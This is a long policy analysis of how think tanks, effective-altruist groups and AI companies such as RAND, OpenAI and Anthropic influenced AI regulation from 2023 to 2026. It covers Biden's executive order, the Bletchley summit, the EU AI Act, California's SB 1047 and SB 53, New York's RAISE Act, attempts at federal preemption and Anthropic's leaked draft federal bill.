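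Karnofsky published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012 and was sceptical of its case about AI. By 2016 he had made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, and he credited conversations with people in the field for part of the change. This influence came through friends and advisers, five years before Anthropic existed. The interviews in Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* suggest that fellowships can also influence people's careers. Every fellow the donor adviser spoke to felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. However, they were speaking to an organisation that recommends Horizon to donors, and this finding is about their decision to work in government, not their views on which AI laws to pass.

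Horizon could test how its fellowship affects people by comparing fellows with finalists who narrowly missed out. The two groups probably began with similar beliefs and abilities, so if the fellows later wrote much more about catastrophe, or much less about discrimination, the fellowship would be the likely cause.

Measuring the fellows' effect on Congress requires a different comparison, which Horizon's matching process makes possible. Most fellows get several offers, so every year some offices make an offer and lose the fellow to another office. Suppose offices with a fellow sponsor three bills each on catastrophic risk, offices that lost out sponsor 2.5, and the average office in Congress sponsors 0.5. Then most of the gap between offices with a fellow and the average office would come from the kind of office that wants a fellow, and the fellow would account for only about half a bill.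 The same comparison would work for bills on present harms, the subject of the distraction claim.

Nobody appears to have done such a study. The Washington Examiner counted only about 15 congressional offices, so a study could detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one. Adding the offices that took fellows from TechCongress and AAAS would show whether Horizon fellows have a different effect from other technical experts.

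## Government decisions in 2023

In 2023 the White House issued an executive order on AI, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and the European Union agreed on the main terms of its AI Act. AI companies and people worried about existential risk advised or lobbied all three governments. Testimony, letters and released documents can show who had contact with officials, and occasionally who wrote a clause, but not what the officials would have done without the advice.

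### RAND and Biden's executive order

President Biden signed the order on 30 October. Its best-known clause applied to any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). According to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the company had to tell the government about the training run, who held the model's weights, how it guarded them against theft, and the results of its safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplies for national defence. The order targeted models that could help a novice make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or evade human control by deception. Many effective altruists worry most about the last of these dangers, loss of control.

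Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had publicly suggested the same number four months earlier, when he asked Congress in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In September his colleague Jeff Alstott, a former White House official, gave a Senate subcommittee six proposals in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). The table compares the main ideas from both testimonies with what Biden ordered.

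| What RAND's witnesses proposed | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Adopted the duty and the number |
| Companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips (Matheny) or 10,000 (Alstott) | Adopted the duty, for clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Developers of the largest models must protect them from theft | Developers must tell the government how they protect them |
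| An independent assessment, which could hold back an unsafe model | Left out. Companies report their own tests |
| Cloud companies check the identity of anyone training a large model | Planned rules for checks on foreign customers |
| Suppliers of synthetic genetic material screen orders for dangerous sequences | Made screening a condition of federal research money |

The number is the best evidence of RAND's influence, because a drafter could just as easily have chosen 10²⁵, as the European Union did, or 10²⁷. But Matheny may have taken the number from other researchers, and the White House may have consulted them too.

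Accounts differ on what RAND did in private. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked. *Politico* had reported in December 2023 that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting duty. Both accounts could be accurate, because a researcher asked for technical help may well reply with a draft clause.

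In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relied on the *Politico* report in a letter to Matheny. He wrote that the order included all six of Alstott's proposals and would "protect powerful and established AI companies". The first claim is wrong because Biden left out Alstott's third proposal, the independent assessment, which would have restricted frontier developers more than any of the others. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee nine months after he had stepped down.

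The claim about protecting established companies is also weak. Alstott told the Senate that 10²⁶ operations was several times more than anyone had used to train a model, so no existing product reached the threshold. A run of that size would have cost roughly $140 million at 2023 prices, assuming chips that rented for $2 an hour and ran at 40% of their top speed. A startup that couldn't afford such a run had nothing to report, and the paperwork would have added a trivial amount to the costs of a company that could. The threshold for clusters was also higher than RAND had wanted, equivalent to between 25,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips at the time, depending on how one counts operations.

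The reports may have been a first step towards licensing that would benefit incumbents later, and legislators did borrow the number for several later bills. But the independent assessment was the part of RAND's plan that looked most like a licence, so if RAND was working to help incumbents hinder competitors, it failed to get them the most useful clause.

RAND's access was good but not exclusive. The witness list in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows that Matheny testified alongside the head of Hugging Face, which depends on open models, and a partner at the venture capital firm Lux Capital. Dewey Murdick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also testified, so at least two of the witnesses came from Open Philanthropy grantees.

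They also had a former colleague in the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working there in 2021 and 2022, hired Benjamin Buchanan from the center. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He was Biden's special adviser on AI when the order came out. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary during his first appointment, but the government reimbursed it every month, so the money did not come from a donor. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to the president and senior staff. The Washington Examiner itself cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them.

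### The House Science Committee's letter

The order gave new work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which was setting up an AI Safety Institute. On 14 December six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the institute's plans to fund outside research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) quotes their complaint that findings in the field "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from responding to expert criticism. The members asked for a briefing on how NIST would choose which research to fund, and worried that it might pay for tests that didn't measure what they were supposed to, or for research that companies kept secret.

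Nextgov doesn't mention RAND, but VentureBeat reported the following month that Congress was concerned about a possible partnership between RAND and NIST. If the partnership had gone ahead, RAND would have helped write an order that expanded NIST's work and then received some of that work. That would be a more ordinary kind of self-interest than a plot to help Anthropic, and it would deserve scrutiny even if RAND had no ties to effective altruism.

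The committee criticized scientific quality and, in the passages Nextgov quotes, did not accuse the field of serving companies. The critics included the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat, so people with power over NIST were objecting within seven weeks of the order.

### What else was in the order

The White House's order has about eight pages in the Federal Register on present harms, with provisions on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. We would expect it to contain little about such harms if fear of extinction had distracted the White House.

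The housing department had to issue guidance on tenant-screening software that may break fair housing law. The Labor Department had to issue guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and remind employers who monitor staff with AI that they must still pay for every hour worked. The attorney general had a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime prediction. The health department had to set up a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI, including harm from bias. The White House budget office had to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.

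The order also directed agencies to promote competition and to stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, computing power and data against rivals. An order meant to entrench the frontier developers would be unlikely to include this instruction, though the wording gave agencies wide discretion over whether to act.

The order's reporting requirement was binding on companies, but most of its provisions on present harms told agencies to write guidance, produce reports or consider using powers they already had. It only "encouraged" independent regulators to act. Someone who believes that catastrophic risk is used to distract regulators could fairly say that the White House imposed its one firm requirement on developers to address that risk.

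That difference has a good legal explanation. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information relevant to national defence. No similar law let him create a general right to privacy, and Congress had failed for years to pass a law creating one before anyone in Washington was discussing extinction. Discrimination in hiring and housing was already illegal, so guidance on how the law applied to software could have effects. The order also required federal agencies to take precautions when their own systems affected people's rights.

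Cruz also objected to how the order treated present harms. In most of his letter, he argues that the administration wanted to control speech in the name of fighting misinformation. He therefore accuses the order both of serving AI companies and of policing a kind of harm that, according to the distraction version of the claim, those companies want to draw attention away from.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation covered the whole order, including the reporting duty and the provisions on tenant screening and workplace monitoring.

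### Britain turns to existential risk

Britain changed direction faster than the United States. In March 2023 the government published a white paper that proposed no new regulator or immediate legislation and mentioned existential risk only in passing. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. One of the taskforce's main aims was to give Britain its own technology of this kind.

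On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street, and the official statement afterwards mentioned existential threats. The three men signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction the next week. About a week later, Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety. Goanta and colleagues cite the announcement as an example of regulators reacting to public alarm with public relations. They also mention that American and European officials promised to produce a voluntary code of conduct "within weeks".

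In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* that spring about the need to slow down the race to "God-like AI". He had also invested in Anthropic, and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build models like Anthropic's. The taskforce's advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, then one of Anthropic's trustees. Three others were British security officials and one was a doctor. None of these advisers was known mainly for work on discrimination, employment or privacy.

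There is stronger evidence in Britain than in Washington that people worried about existential risk gained access to the government and that its priorities changed soon afterwards. The taskforce began as partly an industrial project, but within a few months it was testing models for dangerous abilities. Matsakis notes in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) that *Politico* had been tracking the growing influence of organisations linked to effective altruism in both Britain and America. However, Sunak had just heard the same warning about existential risk from three company heads and two of the most famous scientists in the field, so we can't tell how much the movement's network contributed to the change.

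The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but the agreement was voluntary.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published a letter of protest to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress and two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, organised the letter. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" and complained that a closed event dominated by large technology companies had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They wrote about people losing their jobs because of an algorithm or having their loan applications judged automatically.

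The guest list supports the complaint about who attended, but some guests tried to widen the agenda. Vice-President Kamala Harris, who led the American delegation, used the occasion to argue that AI's existing harms could be existential for the people who suffer them. In a passage quoted in Cruz's letter, she called misinformation "one of the greatest threats to democracy".

Sunak said in a speech the week before the summit that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because the government needed to understand the models before it wrote laws about them. This resembles the pattern Yew and Judge describe, in which studying safety becomes a reason to postpone legislation, and Britain still has no general law on AI. It fits the claim of distraction better than anything in Biden's order does. But Sunak's government had already ruled out early legislation in March, before it took an interest in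 the risk of extinction, and had introduced a bill that month to loosen the limits on fully automated decisions about people. The alarm that began in May cannot have caused either decision, although it may have made it easier for the government to continue with them.

Parliament did finish one major law on present harms, the Online Safety Act, which received royal assent on 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech. The Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, including AI-generated content, and makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of someone without their consent. Legislators had been working on it for years, and the summit didn't stop them from finishing it.

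The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers announced then that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It tests whether models can help people build chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and it studies how humans could lose control of AI. It also works on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The protesters were right that the institute would do little about discrimination, but "future risks" no longer accurately describes its work.

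### The EU AI Act and Altman's two requests

On 16 May 2023, a week before the Downing Street meeting, Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI systems. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. He said the rules shouldn't slow down small companies, researchers or open-source developers working on a smaller scale. The other company witness, from IBM, opposed a new agency and wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

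OpenAI had meanwhile been asking for lighter regulation in Brussels. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit. After ChatGPT's release, the main dispute was over models that people can use for almost anything. If the law treated such a model as high-risk in itself, its developer would face those duties however customers used it.

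Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, revealed a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations* quotes the paper's central claim: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." OpenAI argued that the risk came from particular uses. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* points out that Microsoft and Google had already made the same argument, which would shift most duties from companies that build general models to their customers.

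OpenAI's lobbying limited an expansion of the law but did not prevent it. Several of its proposed amendments appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation*, Slashdot's summary of Perrigo's article. The Parliament put "foundation models" in a category of their own, with lighter duties than high-risk systems. This still gave developers more obligations than the Commission's original proposal, which had no specific rules for such models.

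Later in May, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat. This looks like hypocrisy next to his Senate testimony, and a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without being much constrained by it would certainly act this way. The licence would mostly affect future systems and depended on a Congress that rarely passes technology laws. The AI Act was close to completion and would affect products already on sale.

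The two positions are nonetheless compatible. Someone who thinks GPT-3 is fairly harmless and its distant successors could be catastrophic would ask for a light rule now and a strict one later. Both requests also suited OpenAI's business, so we can't tell from them whether safety concerns or commercial interest mattered more. We also can't infer much about effective altruism from them, since Microsoft and Google took the same position in Brussels without any comparable tie to the movement.

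The Future of Life Institute, the best-known existential risk group in Brussels, had been asking since 2021 for the act to cover general-purpose models, and it opposed attempts to exempt them. Much of its money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Matsakis lists Open Philanthropy among its funders. Goanta and colleagues mention that researchers in AI ethics, the field of Gebru and her co-authors, were also urging the Parliament to define general-purpose AI broadly. The two camps that had quarrelled over the pause letter in March were therefore asking European legislators for much the same thing, and large companies were resisting it.

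Companies were well placed to resist. According to Goanta and colleagues, the Commission's 2021 consultation on the act received 303 contributions, of which 52% came from businesses and their associations, 17% from non-governmental organisations and 6% from academic institutions. Contributions may differ greatly in influence, but these figures show that European officials didn't depend on one movement for advice.

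The most serious threat to the rules came from Mistral, a small French startup founded in April 2023. It published open models and argued that the law should regulate applications rather than the models underneath. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of its advisers and shareholders. In November the French, German and Italian governments proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. Much of this fits the claim about hindering competitors, because a young rival complained that the rules would hold it back. But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which the rules would benefit according to that claim, had also lobbied for lighter duties.

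Negotiators reached a deal in early December. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of this. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have further duties, including safety tests and reports of serious incidents, unless they can show that a model doesn't pose the level of risk the threshold is meant to identify. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one. Mistral won some relief for open models but not the exemption it wanted. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies.

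The act also contains much stronger rules on present harms than anything Biden ordered. It bans social scoring, the indiscriminate collection of face images from the internet, and most software meant to read emotions at work or in schools. It sets binding requirements for systems used to sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. Most of these rules date from the 2021 proposal, and they stayed in the act even as the Commission's president publicly repeated the warning about extinction in 2023.

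### What governments might have done anyway

Some officials say their worries about AI did not come from effective altruists. Mark Beall, who once led AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat that many of the people responsible for national security had started work on AI well before the movement reached Washington, and that officials had tracked AI's risks independently. Beall now runs a company that sells AI testing to governments, so he benefits if people take the risks seriously, but he says the company has accepted no philanthropic money. Opinion was divided even within RAND, where researcher Marek Posard told VentureBeat that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" for AI policy, given the real problems that already existed.

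The Trump administration later revoked Biden's order, opposed state laws on AI and disliked effective altruists. Yet by May 2026 it was considering government review of powerful models before release, an idea its officials had mocked, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Fortune (2026) connects the change to the uproar over Mythos, an Anthropic model, and to growing concern about cyberwarfare. Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued that year, shares some tasks with Biden's order and expands voluntary oversight of advanced models. The Congressional Research Service notes that it does not introduce formal licensing.

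This suggests that a government with no sympathy for the movement may adopt similar measures once models become alarming enough. If so, RAND's main contribution in 2023 may have been to bring the policy forward by a couple of years and supply a number for it. But this is an imperfect test, because governments' actions in 2023 had given Trump's officials ideas to copy and a testing body to use, and it was Anthropic that had drawn attention to what Mythos could do.

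The White House files probably contain better evidence about the 2023 order. If they include RAND's drafts, a reader could compare those with earlier versions by the president's staff and see which clauses appeared only after RAND sent its drafts. The public can start requesting Biden's records in January 2030 under the Presidential Records Act.

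## Positions taken on bills from 2024 to 2026

Companies' letters about bills are a better test of these accusations than their speeches, because a company responding to a bill has to say which clauses it wants and which it would delete.

Five measures drew the clearest responses. California's SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act (2025) dealt with catastrophic risk. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A dash in the table means the company's position isn't clear from letters or official statements.

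| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Ten-year moratorium | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main terms | Safety plans, tests, audits, a shutdown switch, liability for catastrophes | Published safety plans, incident reports | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports | States stop enforcing most AI laws | Safety plans, outside evaluations, court orders to suspend models, some state laws overridden |
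| Who it covers | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers above $500 million in revenue | All states | Models above 10²⁵ operations, with a $500 million revenue test |
| Outcome | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | Governor signed it, September 2025 | Governor signed it, December 2025 | Senate removed it, July 2025 | Anthropic promised revisions, October 2026 |
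| Groups linked to effective altruism | For | For | For | Against | Largely critical |
| Anthropic | Against unless amended (July), mildly favourable (August) | For | Critical of the first version, welcomed the final one | Against | Its own proposal |
| OpenAI | Against | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Welcomed the final version | Wanted federal relief from state laws | – |
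| Google | Against | – | – | Wanted federal law to override state laws | – |
| Meta | Against | Called the signed law a positive step | Against the first version, through the AI Alliance | Reportedly lobbied for it | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Mostly critical | Against | For | – |

### SB 1047 and its opponents

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains that developers of the most expensive models would have had to test whether a model could help people attack public infrastructure or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Wiener also wanted to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and set up CalCompute, a public alternative to the few big cloud computing companies. A bill meant to entrench those companies would be unlikely to create a public competitor to them.

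The version of the bill that legislators were considering in July required a developer to have a written safety plan, an outside auditor and the ability to shut its model down. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance on the plans. The attorney general could sue before a model had hurt anyone, and the penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

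These duties applied only to a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million. The cost condition addresses Ball's worry that a fixed compute threshold reaches smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. If prices halve every two years, a training run that cost $140 million in 2023 would cost less than $100 million about a year later, and the bill would no longer cover it. But the state could have changed the definition from 2027, so startups couldn't count on this protection permanently.

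The political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode) co-sponsored the bill. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps to draft or promote a bill, so sponsorship is much more direct evidence of influence than a fellow's presence in a Senate office. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, and the *Stanford Review* has traced Encode's links to effective altruism.

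Most large companies opposed the bill. Google told legislators that it would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A Reuters report in ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta. NetChoice (2024), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, joined other groups in asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill and called the harms "entirely theoretical". Companies that were using fear of catastrophe to win regulation would probably not want their trade association to dismiss that fear.

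OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter on 21 August that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate to introduce licensing. Congress had passed no strict rules by the time of the letter, so OpenAI's position would have left frontier models without binding rules for some time, though OpenAI could reply that it still wanted strict federal rules. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision" of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

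OpenAI's letter fits neither version of the claim well. The company opposed costly rules that exempted small developers. It also told Wiener that states could legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and it offered to help. The offer may not have meant much, since Wiener complained the same month that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 were also opposing some or all of the roughly 30 other AI bills still before the legislature. He didn't name the companies.

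Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the distraction argument against SB 1047. In a letter, she objected that Wiener had concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination. OpenAI, a frontier developer, then used her letter to argue against the bill, quoting another passage, on companies leaving California.

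Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that the bill would benefit big tech by handicapping entrepreneurs and open-source projects. Big companies have "armies of lawyers", it wrote, while startups would have to pay outside counsel. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier compliance-cost example, and it would be right if the bill covered startups.

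The firm's evidence that it did was weak. It pointed out that several AI startups had raised well over $100 million, but the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model. It also counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning (further training) a model the bill already covered. None of the three was a fine-tuned version of a covered model, and the threshold for a model trained from scratch was 10²⁶ operations.

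### How Anthropic's position changed

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form". It promised to support the bill if legislators adopted all of its amendments, but left its position open if they adopted only some.

Anthropic mainly wanted to limit what the state could do before any harm occurred. Under its proposal, the state could act beforehand only if a developer failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Companies would decide what to put in their plans, but if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic also asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove references to perjury, narrow the whistleblower protections, and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

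Legislators made many of these changes in mid-August. Zeff (2024) reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that they had weakened the bill on Anthropic's advice. Wiener called the amendments he had accepted "very reasonable".

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). Legislators had removed the division from the bill and greatly narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. They had kept identity checks on cloud customers, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that Anthropic thought people could abuse. Amodei described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the one Anthropic wanted.

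In July 2024, Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 unless it was amended. By August it had moved to lukewarm approval, though its CEO, Dario Amodei, did not ask Governor Newsom to sign the bill. Critics who say Anthropic fought the bill omit its August position, and defenders who say it endorsed the bill omit its July one.

Most of Anthropic's amendments would have made the law easier for Anthropic to comply with, which supports the complaint that companies prefer weak laws. They don't fit the claim that companies use regulation to hinder competitors. Anthropic wanted to let a state agency raise the compute threshold so that the law would cover fewer models, and to exempt any company that fine-tunes somebody else's model unless it spent at least $10 million doing so.

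Anthropic's request that legislators delete a pricing clause from the July text deserves more suspicion. The clause would have required uniform prices for computing power and AI models, and Anthropic correctly said that it had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes. But startups, which can't negotiate bulk discounts, might have gained from uniform prices, and two of Anthropic's largest shareholders, Amazon and Google, sell computing power. Yandle recommended looking at this kind of clause, but we can't tell from the letter alone which reason mattered.

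Newsom vetoed the bill in September. One of his objections was that its threshold, which protected small developers, limited it to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. Amodei has pointed to the law's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Few companies of that size could afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but one that did would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, although it wouldn't have to publish a safety plan.

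SB 53 resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. Companies write their own safety plans and have 15 days to report most incidents, and the state can fine them for breaking or misrepresenting the plans. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it contrasted this approach with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

In 2024, Anthropic had proposed liability for catastrophes, but legislators left it out of SB 53. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor" in its strength. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply in full. The omission of liability makes his account plausible, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's lobbyists asked for in private in 2025.

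A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office describes SB 53 as turning the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, to "establish a level playing field". This gives some support to the claim that the bill hinders competitors, because those companies already had safety plans and so had less to do than a newcomer that must write one. The bill fits the pattern Yandle described, in which a rule requires what some producers already do.

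But the newcomer doesn't need a plan until its revenue reaches $500 million, and by then writing one is a small expense. The advantage probably matters more between large companies. Amodei noted in his August 2024 letter that some AI companies had not adopted a safety plan. A legal requirement to have one would have cost them more than it would have cost Anthropic.

Other companies objected less strongly to SB 53 than they had to SB 1047. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European rules. Meta called the signed law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz gave it some credit for considering startups but warned that it could entrench the biggest companies. That argument is hard to make because the law's main duties fall only on big companies.

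New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that it was too broad and that the fines endangered smaller companies. The second complaint is hard to reconcile with the bill, which covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Anthropic was using startups as an argument against a safety law, as Andreessen Horowitz had done in California.

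Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53 and cut the fines. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so the companies didn't get everything they had wanted in California.

### Attempts to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz each asked the White House for federal action against the growing number of state AI laws. That spring House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws into the budget bill. California House Democrats warned the Senate that the moratorium would stop the state from enforcing laws on present concerns, such as one requiring transparency when medical providers use AI to communicate with patients.

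Supporters of the moratorium didn't argue for it by warning of extinction, although the claim that such warnings distract regulators predicts an outcome like this. Sacks and Andreessen thought the warnings were overblown. Amodei, who does warn of extinction, opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay that June and asked Congress for transparency rules instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

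Republicans tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. Meanwhile, the White House was preparing an executive order against state laws. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, a leaked version described SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" about catastrophic risk and blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws in California and Colorado. Colorado's law protects people from discrimination by automated systems, not from extinction, so officials were using the accusation of capture to attack a law on a present harm.

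By June 2026, legislators had a more serious proposal, a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the bill would override state laws on how companies develop models, but not laws on how people use them, and the override would end after three years. A discrimination law like Colorado's is mostly about use, so it would largely survive.

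LawAI, a legal research institute that grew out of the effective altruism movement, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework. But it thought Congress should not pass the draft unless it was changed to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies more power. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which developed from the draft and would require licensed outside evaluators to assess frontier developers.

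Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports a warning from policy analysts that a national law might set a maximum level of protection instead of a minimum. A maximum could benefit companies greatly, because states such as California could no longer pass stronger laws and only Congress could strengthen the rules. A large company might reasonably accept moderate duties now in exchange for that limit.

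### Anthropic's leaked draft

*Politico*'s report on 16 October 2026 suggested that Anthropic was seeking such an exchange. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed that the draft bill was Anthropic's and said it represented proposals the company had been promoting since June.

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page bill. The draft would put the Department of Commerce in charge of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The biggest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and pay outside evaluators to examine their models every 180 days. A federal court in Washington could suspend a model, initially for 45 days.

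A suspension would require a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to prove its case in court. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge wouldn't have to defer to Commerce or to the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft doesn't also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

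The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a licence, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete for business by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Hashim credits the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in other ways, including its requirements for how developers secure their models and handle AI that automates AI research.

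The draft would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. It would never allow Commerce to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. If Congress passed it and then passed no other law on the subject for ten years, Anthropic would operate for that time under terms its own staff had written. The company was also asking for this privately while its chief executive was publicly calling for a slowdown, which makes the draft better evidence of self-interest than anything in its 2024 letters.

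But this kind of self-interest doesn't fit either version of the claim. Google, OpenAI and any smaller developer the draft covers would gain as much as Anthropic from a high bar for suspending models. The draft also leaves alone state laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and civil rights, so it doesn't remove the main protections against present harms. Hashim's own explanation is that the Trump administration had been targeting Anthropic and the company wanted to protect itself. I expect many ordinary companies would ask for the same thing.

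Safety groups still reacted angrily. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Calvin was "viscerally angry". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the harm thresholds came from California law. He promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who worries a lot about existential risk, quotes Cimino's statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

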